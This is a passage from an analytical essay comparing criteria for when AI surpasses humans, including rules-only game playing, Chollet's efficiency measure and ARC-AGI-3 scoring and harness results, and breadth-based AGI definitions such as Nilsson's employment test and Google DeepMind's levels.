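Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as having no knowledge of the rules, which is slightly too strong. MuZero still received a list of the legal moves in the current position, though not in the positions it simulated. In chess, the developers also gave it the last 100 positions as input, instead of the eight AlphaZero received, so that it could predict draws correctly. Chess allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and a designer who didn't know this rule would have had no reason to choose 100.

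The programs in the table are therefore free of human help in two different ways. MuZero received less information than a general game player, which is given all the rules, but its builders knew which games it would play and could test their design on them. The builders of a general game player must finish their work before they see the game. Pell objected to the builders' work, so only keeping the game secret from them fully answers his complaint.

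A program that practises for hours is also hard to compare with one that reads the rules and starts to play. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) suggested giving each program the same total time on a new game and letting it choose how much of that time to spend on unscored practice. It could not return to practice after switching to the scored phase. A program that reasons from the rules could switch at once. Schaul and colleagues let the program choose when to switch because a score based on improvement would reward playing badly at first.

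They would draw the games at random from everything that can be written in a game description language, and add up the results as

score = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*,

where *V* is the program's average reward in a game, and *K* measures the game's complexity by the length of its description and the time needed to run it. A random draw makes it difficult for builders to prepare, and it also prevents them from choosing games that suit their program. The weights are more questionable. A game whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much, so a program could get a high score from very simple games while playing anything like chess badly.

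### Rules in ordinary language

Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a "Gardner test", named after Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for the magazine. The machine would receive the rules only when the game begins, in a language such as English rather than in logical formulas, from which people seldom learn games. It would then have to play well without human help, and breaking a rule even once would count as failure.

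Following the rules perfectly is a separate requirement from beating people, who also sometimes make illegal moves. The proposal does not mention human opponents either. To test whether machines surpass humans, testers would have to give a person the same page of rules at the same time. The suggested first games are also a poor choice for a test that depends on unfamiliar games, since they include Connect Four and Hex, about which people have published a great deal. Gardner's odder variants, such as tic-tac-toe in which the first player to complete a line loses, seem more promising, though he published those too.

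Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, built a system that does much of what the Gardner test requires. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the written rules of a game and the records of five games played with random moves. The model wrote a Python program, called a code world model, that lists the legal moves, updates the position and determines the result. Automatic tests compared the program with the five records and returned any errors to the model, which revised the program until it passed or the budget ran out. A standard Monte Carlo search, not the language model, then chose each move by running 1,000 simulations with the program. For games with hidden cards, the model also wrote code to guess possible hidden cards from what the player had seen.

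The system played ten games, four of which Lehrach and colleagues had invented so that they could not be in any model's training data. In each of the five games without hidden information, the model wrote a correct program. The player that searched with this program did about as well as one that searched with the game's real code, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. In the five games with hidden information, the system beat or matched Gemini in four and lost at Hand of War, one of the invented games. Its good result at gin rummy means little, because Gemini often forfeited by failing to produce a valid move. The gin rummy code was still wrong on more than a fifth of the test positions after 500 calls to the model, apparently because the scoring has so many stages.

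Lehrach and colleagues show that a machine can learn to play competently from a page of English rules without a programmer. Because they tested no human players, their results don't show that it can beat people at a game new to both. The five sample games also gave the machine slightly more than the rules. In the main experiments on hidden-information games, the samples included the hidden cards, though the results against Gemini still held when Lehrach and colleagues withheld those cards.

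Passing the tests does not guarantee that the code is right. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, added a tie-break rule to a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. Code that lacked the rule could pass every test, because the sample games might never involve it. A player using that code then scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, while two players with the full rules scored about 49.5% against each other. If a rule affects a fraction *r* of random games, and missing it costs a player *C*, the expected loss from relying on *N* sample games is

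*C* × (1 − *r*)^*N*.

In this case *C* is 0.091 and *r* is 0.025. With five sample games, as in Lehrach and colleagues' experiments, the expected loss is 0.080, so the samples provide almost no protection. With 100 games, it falls to 0.007.

The formula covers only rules that never appear in the samples. Aguilar Martín also found that the models could not work out a missing rule when the samples included its effects, even when he added more examples chosen to display it. The models accurately translated the rules they received into code but did not discover others. In *DiG-bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 69 of 70 games with the rules and 18 without them.

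### Whether any player starts from the rules alone

A language model's training data covers chess, Go, poker and most other published games, and contains a great deal of advice on how to win them. If the model plays one of these games well after being shown the rules, it may be drawing on that material. The criterion is therefore much harder to apply to language models than to AlphaZero, whose developers could list everything they had given it.

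One response is to use games newer than the model. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) introduces hexfolk, a strategy game written in November 2026 for this reason. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used 360 games that a computer had generated from written rules. A model can't remember a new game, but it may remember similar ones. One of the games Lehrach and colleagues invented is a generalized form of chess, and a model trained on chess books already has a good estimate of a queen's value.

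Another response is to disguise the game. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave language models the GDL rules of 35 games and asked them to work out the position after five moves. They then replaced meaningful names such as "capture" with other words or with random characters, which left the logic of each game unchanged. The table shows the share of positions that two of the models got exactly right.

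| Names used in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 39% |
| Random characters | 64% | 8% |
| Numbered terms | 58% | 8% |
| Unrelated dictionary words | 52% | 1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild and conclude that the models did not need to have seen similar descriptions before. This is reasonable for Gemini, but GPT-OSS lost most of its ability. The decline does not prove that the models had memorized the games, because people would also find it harder to follow a game in which the rook is called "chair". The experiment tested only whether the models could apply the rules, not whether they could win.

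One error involved a trading game called *farmers*, whose description accidentally left out the rule that players lose their old goods when they acquire goods of another kind. The models applied the missing rule anyway. This would fail the Gardner test, since they did not follow the rules as written. It also shows them using knowledge that did not come from the rules, because they filled the gap with a rule that would make sense in such a game.

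The main difficulty with requiring a machine to learn from the rules alone is that people may not learn that way themselves. Adults learning a new board game have played others. They expect that losing pieces is bad, that a threat on two sides is hard to meet and that an opponent may be bluffing. Strong players have usually had much more help. Kasparov learned chess from teachers, books and other people's games, so he would fail a test that excluded human examples.

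Supporters of the criterion can reply that it was never meant to exclude general knowledge. Genesereth says there should be a balance between a machine that starts with nothing and one that starts with everything people know. He and Pell object to knowledge that somebody prepared for the task at hand. On this looser reading, a language model may use what it has read about other games, just as a person may, provided that nobody has written about the game being tested. On a strict reading, the machine may have only the rules, a standard that AlphaZero nearly meets and every language model fails. The same ambiguity affects survey questions that ask when AI will manage a task without task-specific knowledge.

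The looser reading seems better for comparing machines with humans, because it holds both to the same standard. The strict reading is better for testing whether a skill requires human knowledge. AlphaZero's rediscovery of the standard chess openings is impressive evidence that skill at chess does not, whether or not it is fair to compare AlphaZero with Kasparov.

### The cost of refusing help

A program that meets the rules-only criterion may be weaker than one that does not. Li and colleagues used a language model to invent better search methods for general game playing. Their methods ranked above the usual baseline in about 70% of the 360 generated games. But engines built for a single game won nearly every match against their programs at medium and high difficulty. Even against the engines' easiest settings, the general programs scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in Go on a small board,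 though they scored 32% to 41% in Othello. Li and colleagues conclude that a good search cannot make up for poor knowledge of which positions are worth reaching.

A chess engine is enough for someone who only wants to win at chess. The rules-only criterion is useful to someone who wants to know what the machine could do with a game that has no engine yet. But "surpass" is an awkward word for what the criterion measures, since Stockfish beats grandmasters no matter how much people helped to write it.

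The criterion is also difficult to apply to tasks without a complete set of rules. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the successes of self-play had come in settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. No set of rules defines what pneumonia looks like on a chest scan. A program has to learn that from patients' scans, usually labeled by radiologists, and a criterion that excludes human examples would rule out the whole task.

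Mathematics is closer to a game, because a proof checker such as Lean applies fixed rules. OpenAI's October solutions would still fail the strict reading, because the model had learned from human mathematics. They do much better on the looser reading, because nobody could have given the model the answers to open problems.

Neither reading limits how much a machine may practise. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, which would take a person about 12,000 years at ten games a day.

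## The view that a machine must learn as efficiently as a person

Under the efficiency criterion, a machine surpasses humans only when it can become good at a new task with no more prior knowledge and practice than a person needs. AlphaZero played 44 million games while learning chess, far more than Kasparov had played when he became world champion at 22.

### Skill that developers can buy

The AI researcher François Chollet made the best-known case for this criterion in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it. They can write knowledge of the task into a program, as Deep Blue's builders did, or supply almost unlimited practice, as AlphaZero's did. With enough of either, a program can become very good at a fixed task and still be helpless when the task changes slightly. Chollet proposed to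 measure how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, which he called skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of *w* × *S* × *G* / (*P* + *E*).

*S* is the skill the system reaches at a task, and *w* is how much the task matters to whoever sets the test. *G* is the generalization difficulty, which is near 0 if the training examples contain the answer and higher if the learner has to go beyond them. *P* (priors) is how much of the solution the system contained before it started to learn. *E* (experience) is how much the system could have learned from its practice that it did not already know, so *E* increases each time a slow learner repeats a lesson it has not yet absorbed.

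Suppose two systems master the same task, with *w* and *S* both 1 and *G* equal to 0.6. One has *P* = 0.2 and *E* = 0.4, so it scores 0.6/0.6, or 1. The other has *P* = 0.5 and *E* = 1.9, so it scores 0.6/2.4, or 0.25. They perform the task equally well, but the first is four times as intelligent by this measure.

Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because Chollet defined *G*, *P* and *E* using the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and no general method finds that program. He therefore designed tests that leave little room for differences in *P* and *E*. The first was ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles on which o3 scored 87.5% in 2024. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to infer from a few examples, and requires only knowledge that nearly everyone has.

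With enough training data, developers may have been able to produce skill at these puzzles too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, argues that recent models have trained, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In one of its examples, a Gemini 3 model received a puzzle as a grid of numbers and, in its reasoning, called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

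### Games without instructions

The foundation, usually called ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small video games that the foundation's designers made for it. Anyone can play 25 of them, and ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions do not help.

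Unlike a program that learns a game from its rules alone, a player in ARC-AGI-3 has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what winning involves. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the public games, in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line and the player wins a level by covering all the yellow targets. The third level adds a second mirror line, which the player can move.

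Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to beat by luck, and later ones require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and other agents. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

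### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions that the machine and people take to finish a level they have not seen before. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)². A machine that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores (10/20)², or 25%. Official runs stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so the lowest score for a finished level is 4%. ARC Prize squares the ratio so that a machine gains little from trying things at random until something works.

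Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21 and the last level makes up 6/21 of the score, or 29%. A machine that matches the baseline on the first five levels and takes twice the baseline number of actions on the sixth scores (15 + 6 × 0.25)/21, or 79%. If it never finishes the sixth level, it scores 15/21, or 71%, and greater efficiency on the first five cannot raise that score. The overall result is the average over all games.

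A machine can score more than 100% on a level by using fewer actions than the baseline, up to a cap. ARC Prize's documents give different caps. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* limits the ratio *h*/*a* to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's scoring documentation and its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart*, which lists changes to the scoring software, both limit the level score itself to 115%. The formula is probably a mistake, since the text of *ARC-AGI-3* also gives the cap as 115%.

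The cap affects what a perfect score means, because high scores on some levels can make up for low scores on others. With the official cap, a machine that earns 115% on the first five levels of a six-level game can take 26% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. With the printed formula, it could take more than twice the baseline number of actions. ARC Prize's description of a 100% score as matching the human baseline on every level is therefore only nearly right.

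The human baseline has also changed. The Decoder reported that when the test came out, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could earn more than 100%. On April 14, 2026, ARC Prize raised the cap and switched to the median player among those who finished the level. When the number of finishers is even, the less efficient of the two middle players sets the baseline.

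Suppose eight people finish a level in 20, 22, 25, 28, 30, 34, 40 and 55 actions. The old baseline would be 22 and the new one 30. A machine that took 30 actions would have earned 54% before the change and 100% after it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest possible number of actions unattainable, so the second-best player might have been lucky. And under the old cap, a tester who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. ARC Prize says the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but they matter more for a machine that finishes most levels.

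### Who can finish the games

ARC Prize based the baselines on a study of 458 members of the public (486 according to the technical report), who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they finished. They played each game once, with the same information as the models and no hint that the test involved AI.

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. The designers revised or dropped the games that failed this test, so the 100% figure is partly a result of selection. A game that only one person in five can finish has about a 62% chance of passing when ten people try it.

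In the table of results for the 25 public games, however, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished. The private games are harder, so their completion rate is probably lower.

The rate of 42% may also understate what people can do. Testers had about 20 minutes for each game, and half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes. A tester who was stuck could earn more by moving on to an easier game. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through many games without much effort, but other testers may have given up earlier than they would have with more at stake.

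The baseline excludes people who did not finish a level, so it is well above a typical tester's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A machine that scores 100% has therefore matched a fairly good player on every game, which few if any people would do.

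momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the metric to get the result. That seems too harsh, since ARC Prize published its selection rule and much of its data. But momom2 also complained that the metric hides superhuman performance, which is a fair point. A machine that needs half as many actions as people gets the same total score as one that needs slightly fewer.

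### From below 1% to 99.9%

In March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the following scores and total costs on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

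| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, provider's adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
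| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people or better. The organization had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. The hard part is understanding the game, so in practice the score depends mostly on how many levels the model finishes.

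### Which figure describes the machine

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they retain between moves. The standard harness discards Astra's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes Astra writes in its visible replies. The adapter preserves the reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. It found that the harness made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game from scratch at every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning between moves and condensed the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

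The loss of memory may also explain the odd result at the bottom of the table, where Astra did better in the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. A model that cannot reason in private may reason more in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. This is only a guess, but it fits the fact that the adapter almost removed the differences between effort settings.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives models from every company the same simple interface, and because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%. TNW also argues that an assembled system, not the model OpenAI sells, scored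 99.9%.

But the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so a test in which only the machine forgets its reasoning is a strange way to compare how fast each learns. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and TNW acknowledges that any developer can turn on the same features. The 99.9% figure therefore seems better for comparing Astra with people, while 62.7% is better for comparing it with models tested in the same harness.

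The choice of harness matters less when comparing Astra with ordinary people. If the average tester would score 48% on the public games, and less on the harder private ones, Astra probably did better than the average tester even with the standard harness. The adapter raised it to the level of a good player on nearly every game.

Some harnesses do contain knowledge of the games, so their scores are harder to credit to the model. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses after seeing three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such a score partly measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

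Later harnesses worked on all the public games. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the model write its theory of each game as a program, check it against everything that had happened so far and plan moves with it. This raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% in Anthropic's own coding harness to 99.2%. Han and colleagues improved the standard harness for GPT-5.6 Sol one step at a time.

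| Change, added to those above it | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| None (game frames arrive as text) | 13.3% |
| Frames arrive as pictures | 47.3% |
| More moves and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, condensed when necessary | 65.8% |
| Note files, with advice to build a model of the game | 70.1% |
| All past frames stored for the model to inspect | 94.1% |
| Exact pixel colours on request | 99.0% |

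The largest gain came from replacing rows of numbers with pictures, which is also how people see the games. But when Han and colleagues switched the finished harness back to text, it did about as well. The benefit of each change therefore seems to depend on which others are already in place, so it is hard to say how much of the original failure each accounts for.

The builders could study the games used for these results, and the games may have been in the models' training data. For this reason, ARC Prize does not put public-game scores on its official leaderboard. Astra's results are stronger evidence because the games were private and the adapter was not built for them.

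### What the result cost, and why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each game they finish costs about $35, including the bonus. By this rough calculation, Astra cost about ten times as much per finished game as a person.

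ARC Prize also offers a comparison based on energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the electricity for a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents. This makes people look thousands of times cheaper still, but the comparison is uneven. The price of using a model includes hardware and the company's margin as well as power, while the figure for the brain leaves out the cost of raising and feeding a person.

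OpenAI presented the 99.9% as evidence of AGI, but ARC Prize declined to. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra matched people's efficiency, but only at one kind of skill. The games have fixed rules, clear goals and a small set of possible actions, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. When it released the test, it also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

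This position is consistent, but it means that ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle whether machines learn as efficiently as people. The same reply will be available after the next test, since no finite test covers "any skill". ARC Prize accepts this. It describes its tests as measuring the remaining gap between current AI and people, and expects to replace them as the gap narrows.

### Games made for people to enjoy

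To address the worry that ARC-AGI-3 covers only one kind of game, *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging machines by how well they learn to play any game that people might design and enjoy, given the same amount of play as a person. The paper argues that people invent games to practise skills they need elsewhere, and that the range of human games therefore covers most of what people use their intelligence for.

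The researchers had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the online shop Steam, then played these versions and told the model what to fix. Next, 106 people recruited online each played ten of the games for two minutes apiece. Each of seven models played every game three times. Because the models were too slow to play in real time, the game paused every second while the model chose its next moves.

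In the results from February 2026, the best model scored 8.5% of the human median. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people, counting the pauses. Ying and colleagues doubt that slow reactions explain the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and other games that need little coordination. The models were weakest at games that tested memory, planning or the ability to work out how the game behaves.

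The figure of 8.5% is a geometric mean, so very low scores pull it down sharply. Ying and colleagues set the human median at 100 for each game and raise any score below 1 to 1. A model that matched people on half the games and failed completely on the others would get √(100 × 1), or 10. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and reached 10% to 30% of the human level on most of the others. They beat the human median only at a few easy games.

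AI GameStore is a less pure test of learning than ARC-AGI-3. The models received a description of each game, and the human players had probably played similar games before. Two minutes also leaves little time to learn, so the score depends heavily on skill players already have. Its advantage is that it uses games people chose to play rather than games a laboratory designed to be hard for machines.

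By October, Han and colleagues had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol with their VISTA harness beat the human median on a set of ten AI GameStore games. Ten games are too few to show that it would do so on all 100. Both the model and the harness were new, but the same model did substantially worse with a minimal harness, which suggests that the February scores partly reflected what the models could see and remember.

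In 2011, Julian Togelius and two co-authors proposed drawing test games at random. He and colleagues have since argued that language models fail at games they have not seen. The scores from February and March supported this claim. Astra's September results contradict it, at least for small turn-based games, because Astra finished almost all of a set of private games whose rules and goals it had to discover.

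Results on other games support the same conclusion. Zeng and colleagues tested Astra on the 21 public games of DiG-bench, which are text games with hidden rules. It won 19 at maximum effort with the basic harness, and all 21 with Schema. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial card game released after the model's training cutoff. However, the game is a sequel, so the training data may have included a great deal about its predecessor.

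Togelius and his colleagues could still be right about fast or very long games. ARC-AGI-3 waits for the player, AI GameStore pauses for the models, and *Slay the Spire 2* lets players take turns at their own pace. A model that needs several seconds to choose each move would fail at most action games no matter how quickly it understood them.

### What a count of moves leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that change the game. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, and some harnesses let it practise in a simulation without using any actions. In Schema, the model searches for a plan inside its own program before acting in the real game. On one level, Opus 4.8 needed 65 actions with this planning tool and 233 without it. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it run code, and Astra wrote maps, simulators and search programs for individual games. ARC Prize noted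 that its human testers had no such tools and that these results reflect the model and tools together.

The machine has arguably replaced practice in the game with simulated practice. People do this too, though they can imagine only a few moves ahead. Like a count of moves, Chollet's formula leaves out computation, since its denominator contains only prior knowledge and experience. Counting moves seems right when each attempt is expensive or dangerous, as in a laboratory experiment or surgery, but it is the wrong measure for someone who pays for computing time and can restart the task for free.

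Pretraining is a more serious omission, because Chollet's formula does count prior knowledge against a system. A large language model begins its first ARC-AGI-3 game after training on an enormous amount of text and code, including a great deal about games. Dividing skill by moves alone ignores this training. ARC Prize tries to make it irrelevant by using unfamiliar games that need only basic knowledge, but experience with many other puzzles may still teach a model what designers tend to do. ARC Prize worries that developers could also generate large numbers of similar games and train on those, and no one could tell from a high score whether they had.

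Supporters of the comparison can reply that the human testers already had decades of experience with objects, screens and games, and brains that evolution had shaped over millions of years. Nobody knows how to express this in the same units as a model's training data. Given what each side already knows, Astra learns a new game from fewer moves than most of the people who took the test, and by that criterion it has surpassed them. But regardless of their ARC-AGI-3 scores, a person who has read a few hundred books still seems to make far better use of everything they have experienced than a model that has read millions.

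The test also measures learning only within each game. A tester who played nine games in a session may have become better at such games, while a model usually starts each new game with no memory of the last. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test of whether models improve when they play the same complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. In July, Epoch AI found little evidence that they did. Neither those results, which came before Astra, nor a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is enough to determine whether the newest models can learn this way.

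## The view that a machine must surpass humans across most tasks

Under the breadth criterion, a machine surpasses humans only when it outperforms them on most or all of the tasks they do. ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI because ARC-AGI-3 tests only one kind of skill.

The case for this criterion is that a machine's success at one task may be no evidence that it can do others, whereas a person who wins quiz shows can usually also plan a trip and learn a new job. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Watson, an IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson missed a question about Chicago's airports that any American frequent flier could have answered, and using its technology for insurance or call-centre work would have required significant reprogramming. If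 success at one task is such weak evidence about others, one has to test a machine on a great many tasks to learn whether it outperforms people in general.

### Tests of paid work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the proposal. To pass, AI programs must be able to do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of these jobs they can do acceptably. His examples include computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counselor, so the test covers physical work and work with people as well as office work. He expected colleagues to complain that this was far too difficult, and replied, "Just what do you think human-level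 AI means?"

The test requires breadth, but a machine could pass it by doing every job acceptably and none of them better than people. The fraction of jobs a machine can do also depends on how one counts them. If each job title counts once, geographers carry as much weight as retail salespeople.

Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but its definition has changed. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey from more than a decade earlier, defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) set a much higher standard, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Astra would fail this standard on cost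 alone, because it cost roughly ten times as much as a person for each ARC-AGI-3 game it finished.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) prints the full question, which asks respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted as a jury member. It also asks them to consider "feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could exist even if no employer used it. Summaries of the surveys sometimes omit parts of the question. For example, the abstract of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the milestone as machines "outperforming humans in every possible task", which leaves out cost.

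The same surveys include a separate question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, HLMI would seem to imply FAOL.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition requires better work than Nilsson's test does, but in fewer areas than HLMI, and it sets no condition on cost. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. They also worry that a definition based on economic value requires the system to be deployed, which laws or public opinion might prevent. Because OpenAI closed its robotics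 division in 2021, they infer that the company did not mean to include physical work.

### Tests of human abilities

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a grid instead of a single threshold. One axis is performance, which they measure against adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The other axis is generality, which has only two values, narrow and general. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

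| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
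| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the highest level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated it "Emerging AGI". They do not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They think "Competent AGI" fits many earlier definitions of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to "Exceptional AGI".

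"Competent AGI" is only the second of the five levels, but no person would qualify for it. A machine at that level would match the median accountant at accounting, the median translator at translation and so on, while few people are skilled at more than a handful of specialized tasks.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), suggest several grades of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object to treating generality as all or nothing, and their five grades depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied the tasks are. This correction seems fair, because a system that handles 40% of human tasks isn't narrow in any ordinary sense, but it also can't do most of what people do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels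 or the choice of benchmarks, which leaves both largely to the laboratory that wrote them.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of mental testing. These are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10% of an "AGI Score", and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

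Because this definition concerns basic abilities, it can give a different result from a test of paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues would not count rereading an enormous transcript, or looking up facts the model cannot recall, as good long-term memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", but an employer might not mind them. Conversely, a machine with a perfect score might know too little law to work as a paralegal, because they deliberately leave out specialized professional knowledge.

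*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a different set of ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to measure it separately. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests as the machine, with the same instructions and tools.

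The resulting profile gives the share of people the machine outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not add the ten figures together. They say that a system above the median in all ten can match at least 50% of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be. The real share is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but such a profile would still be unusual.

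| Criterion | What it covers | Who the machine is compared with | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Paid jobs, including physical ones | Workers | Acceptable work in the jobs people do |
| HLMI, early version | Professions | A typical human | At least as good at most |
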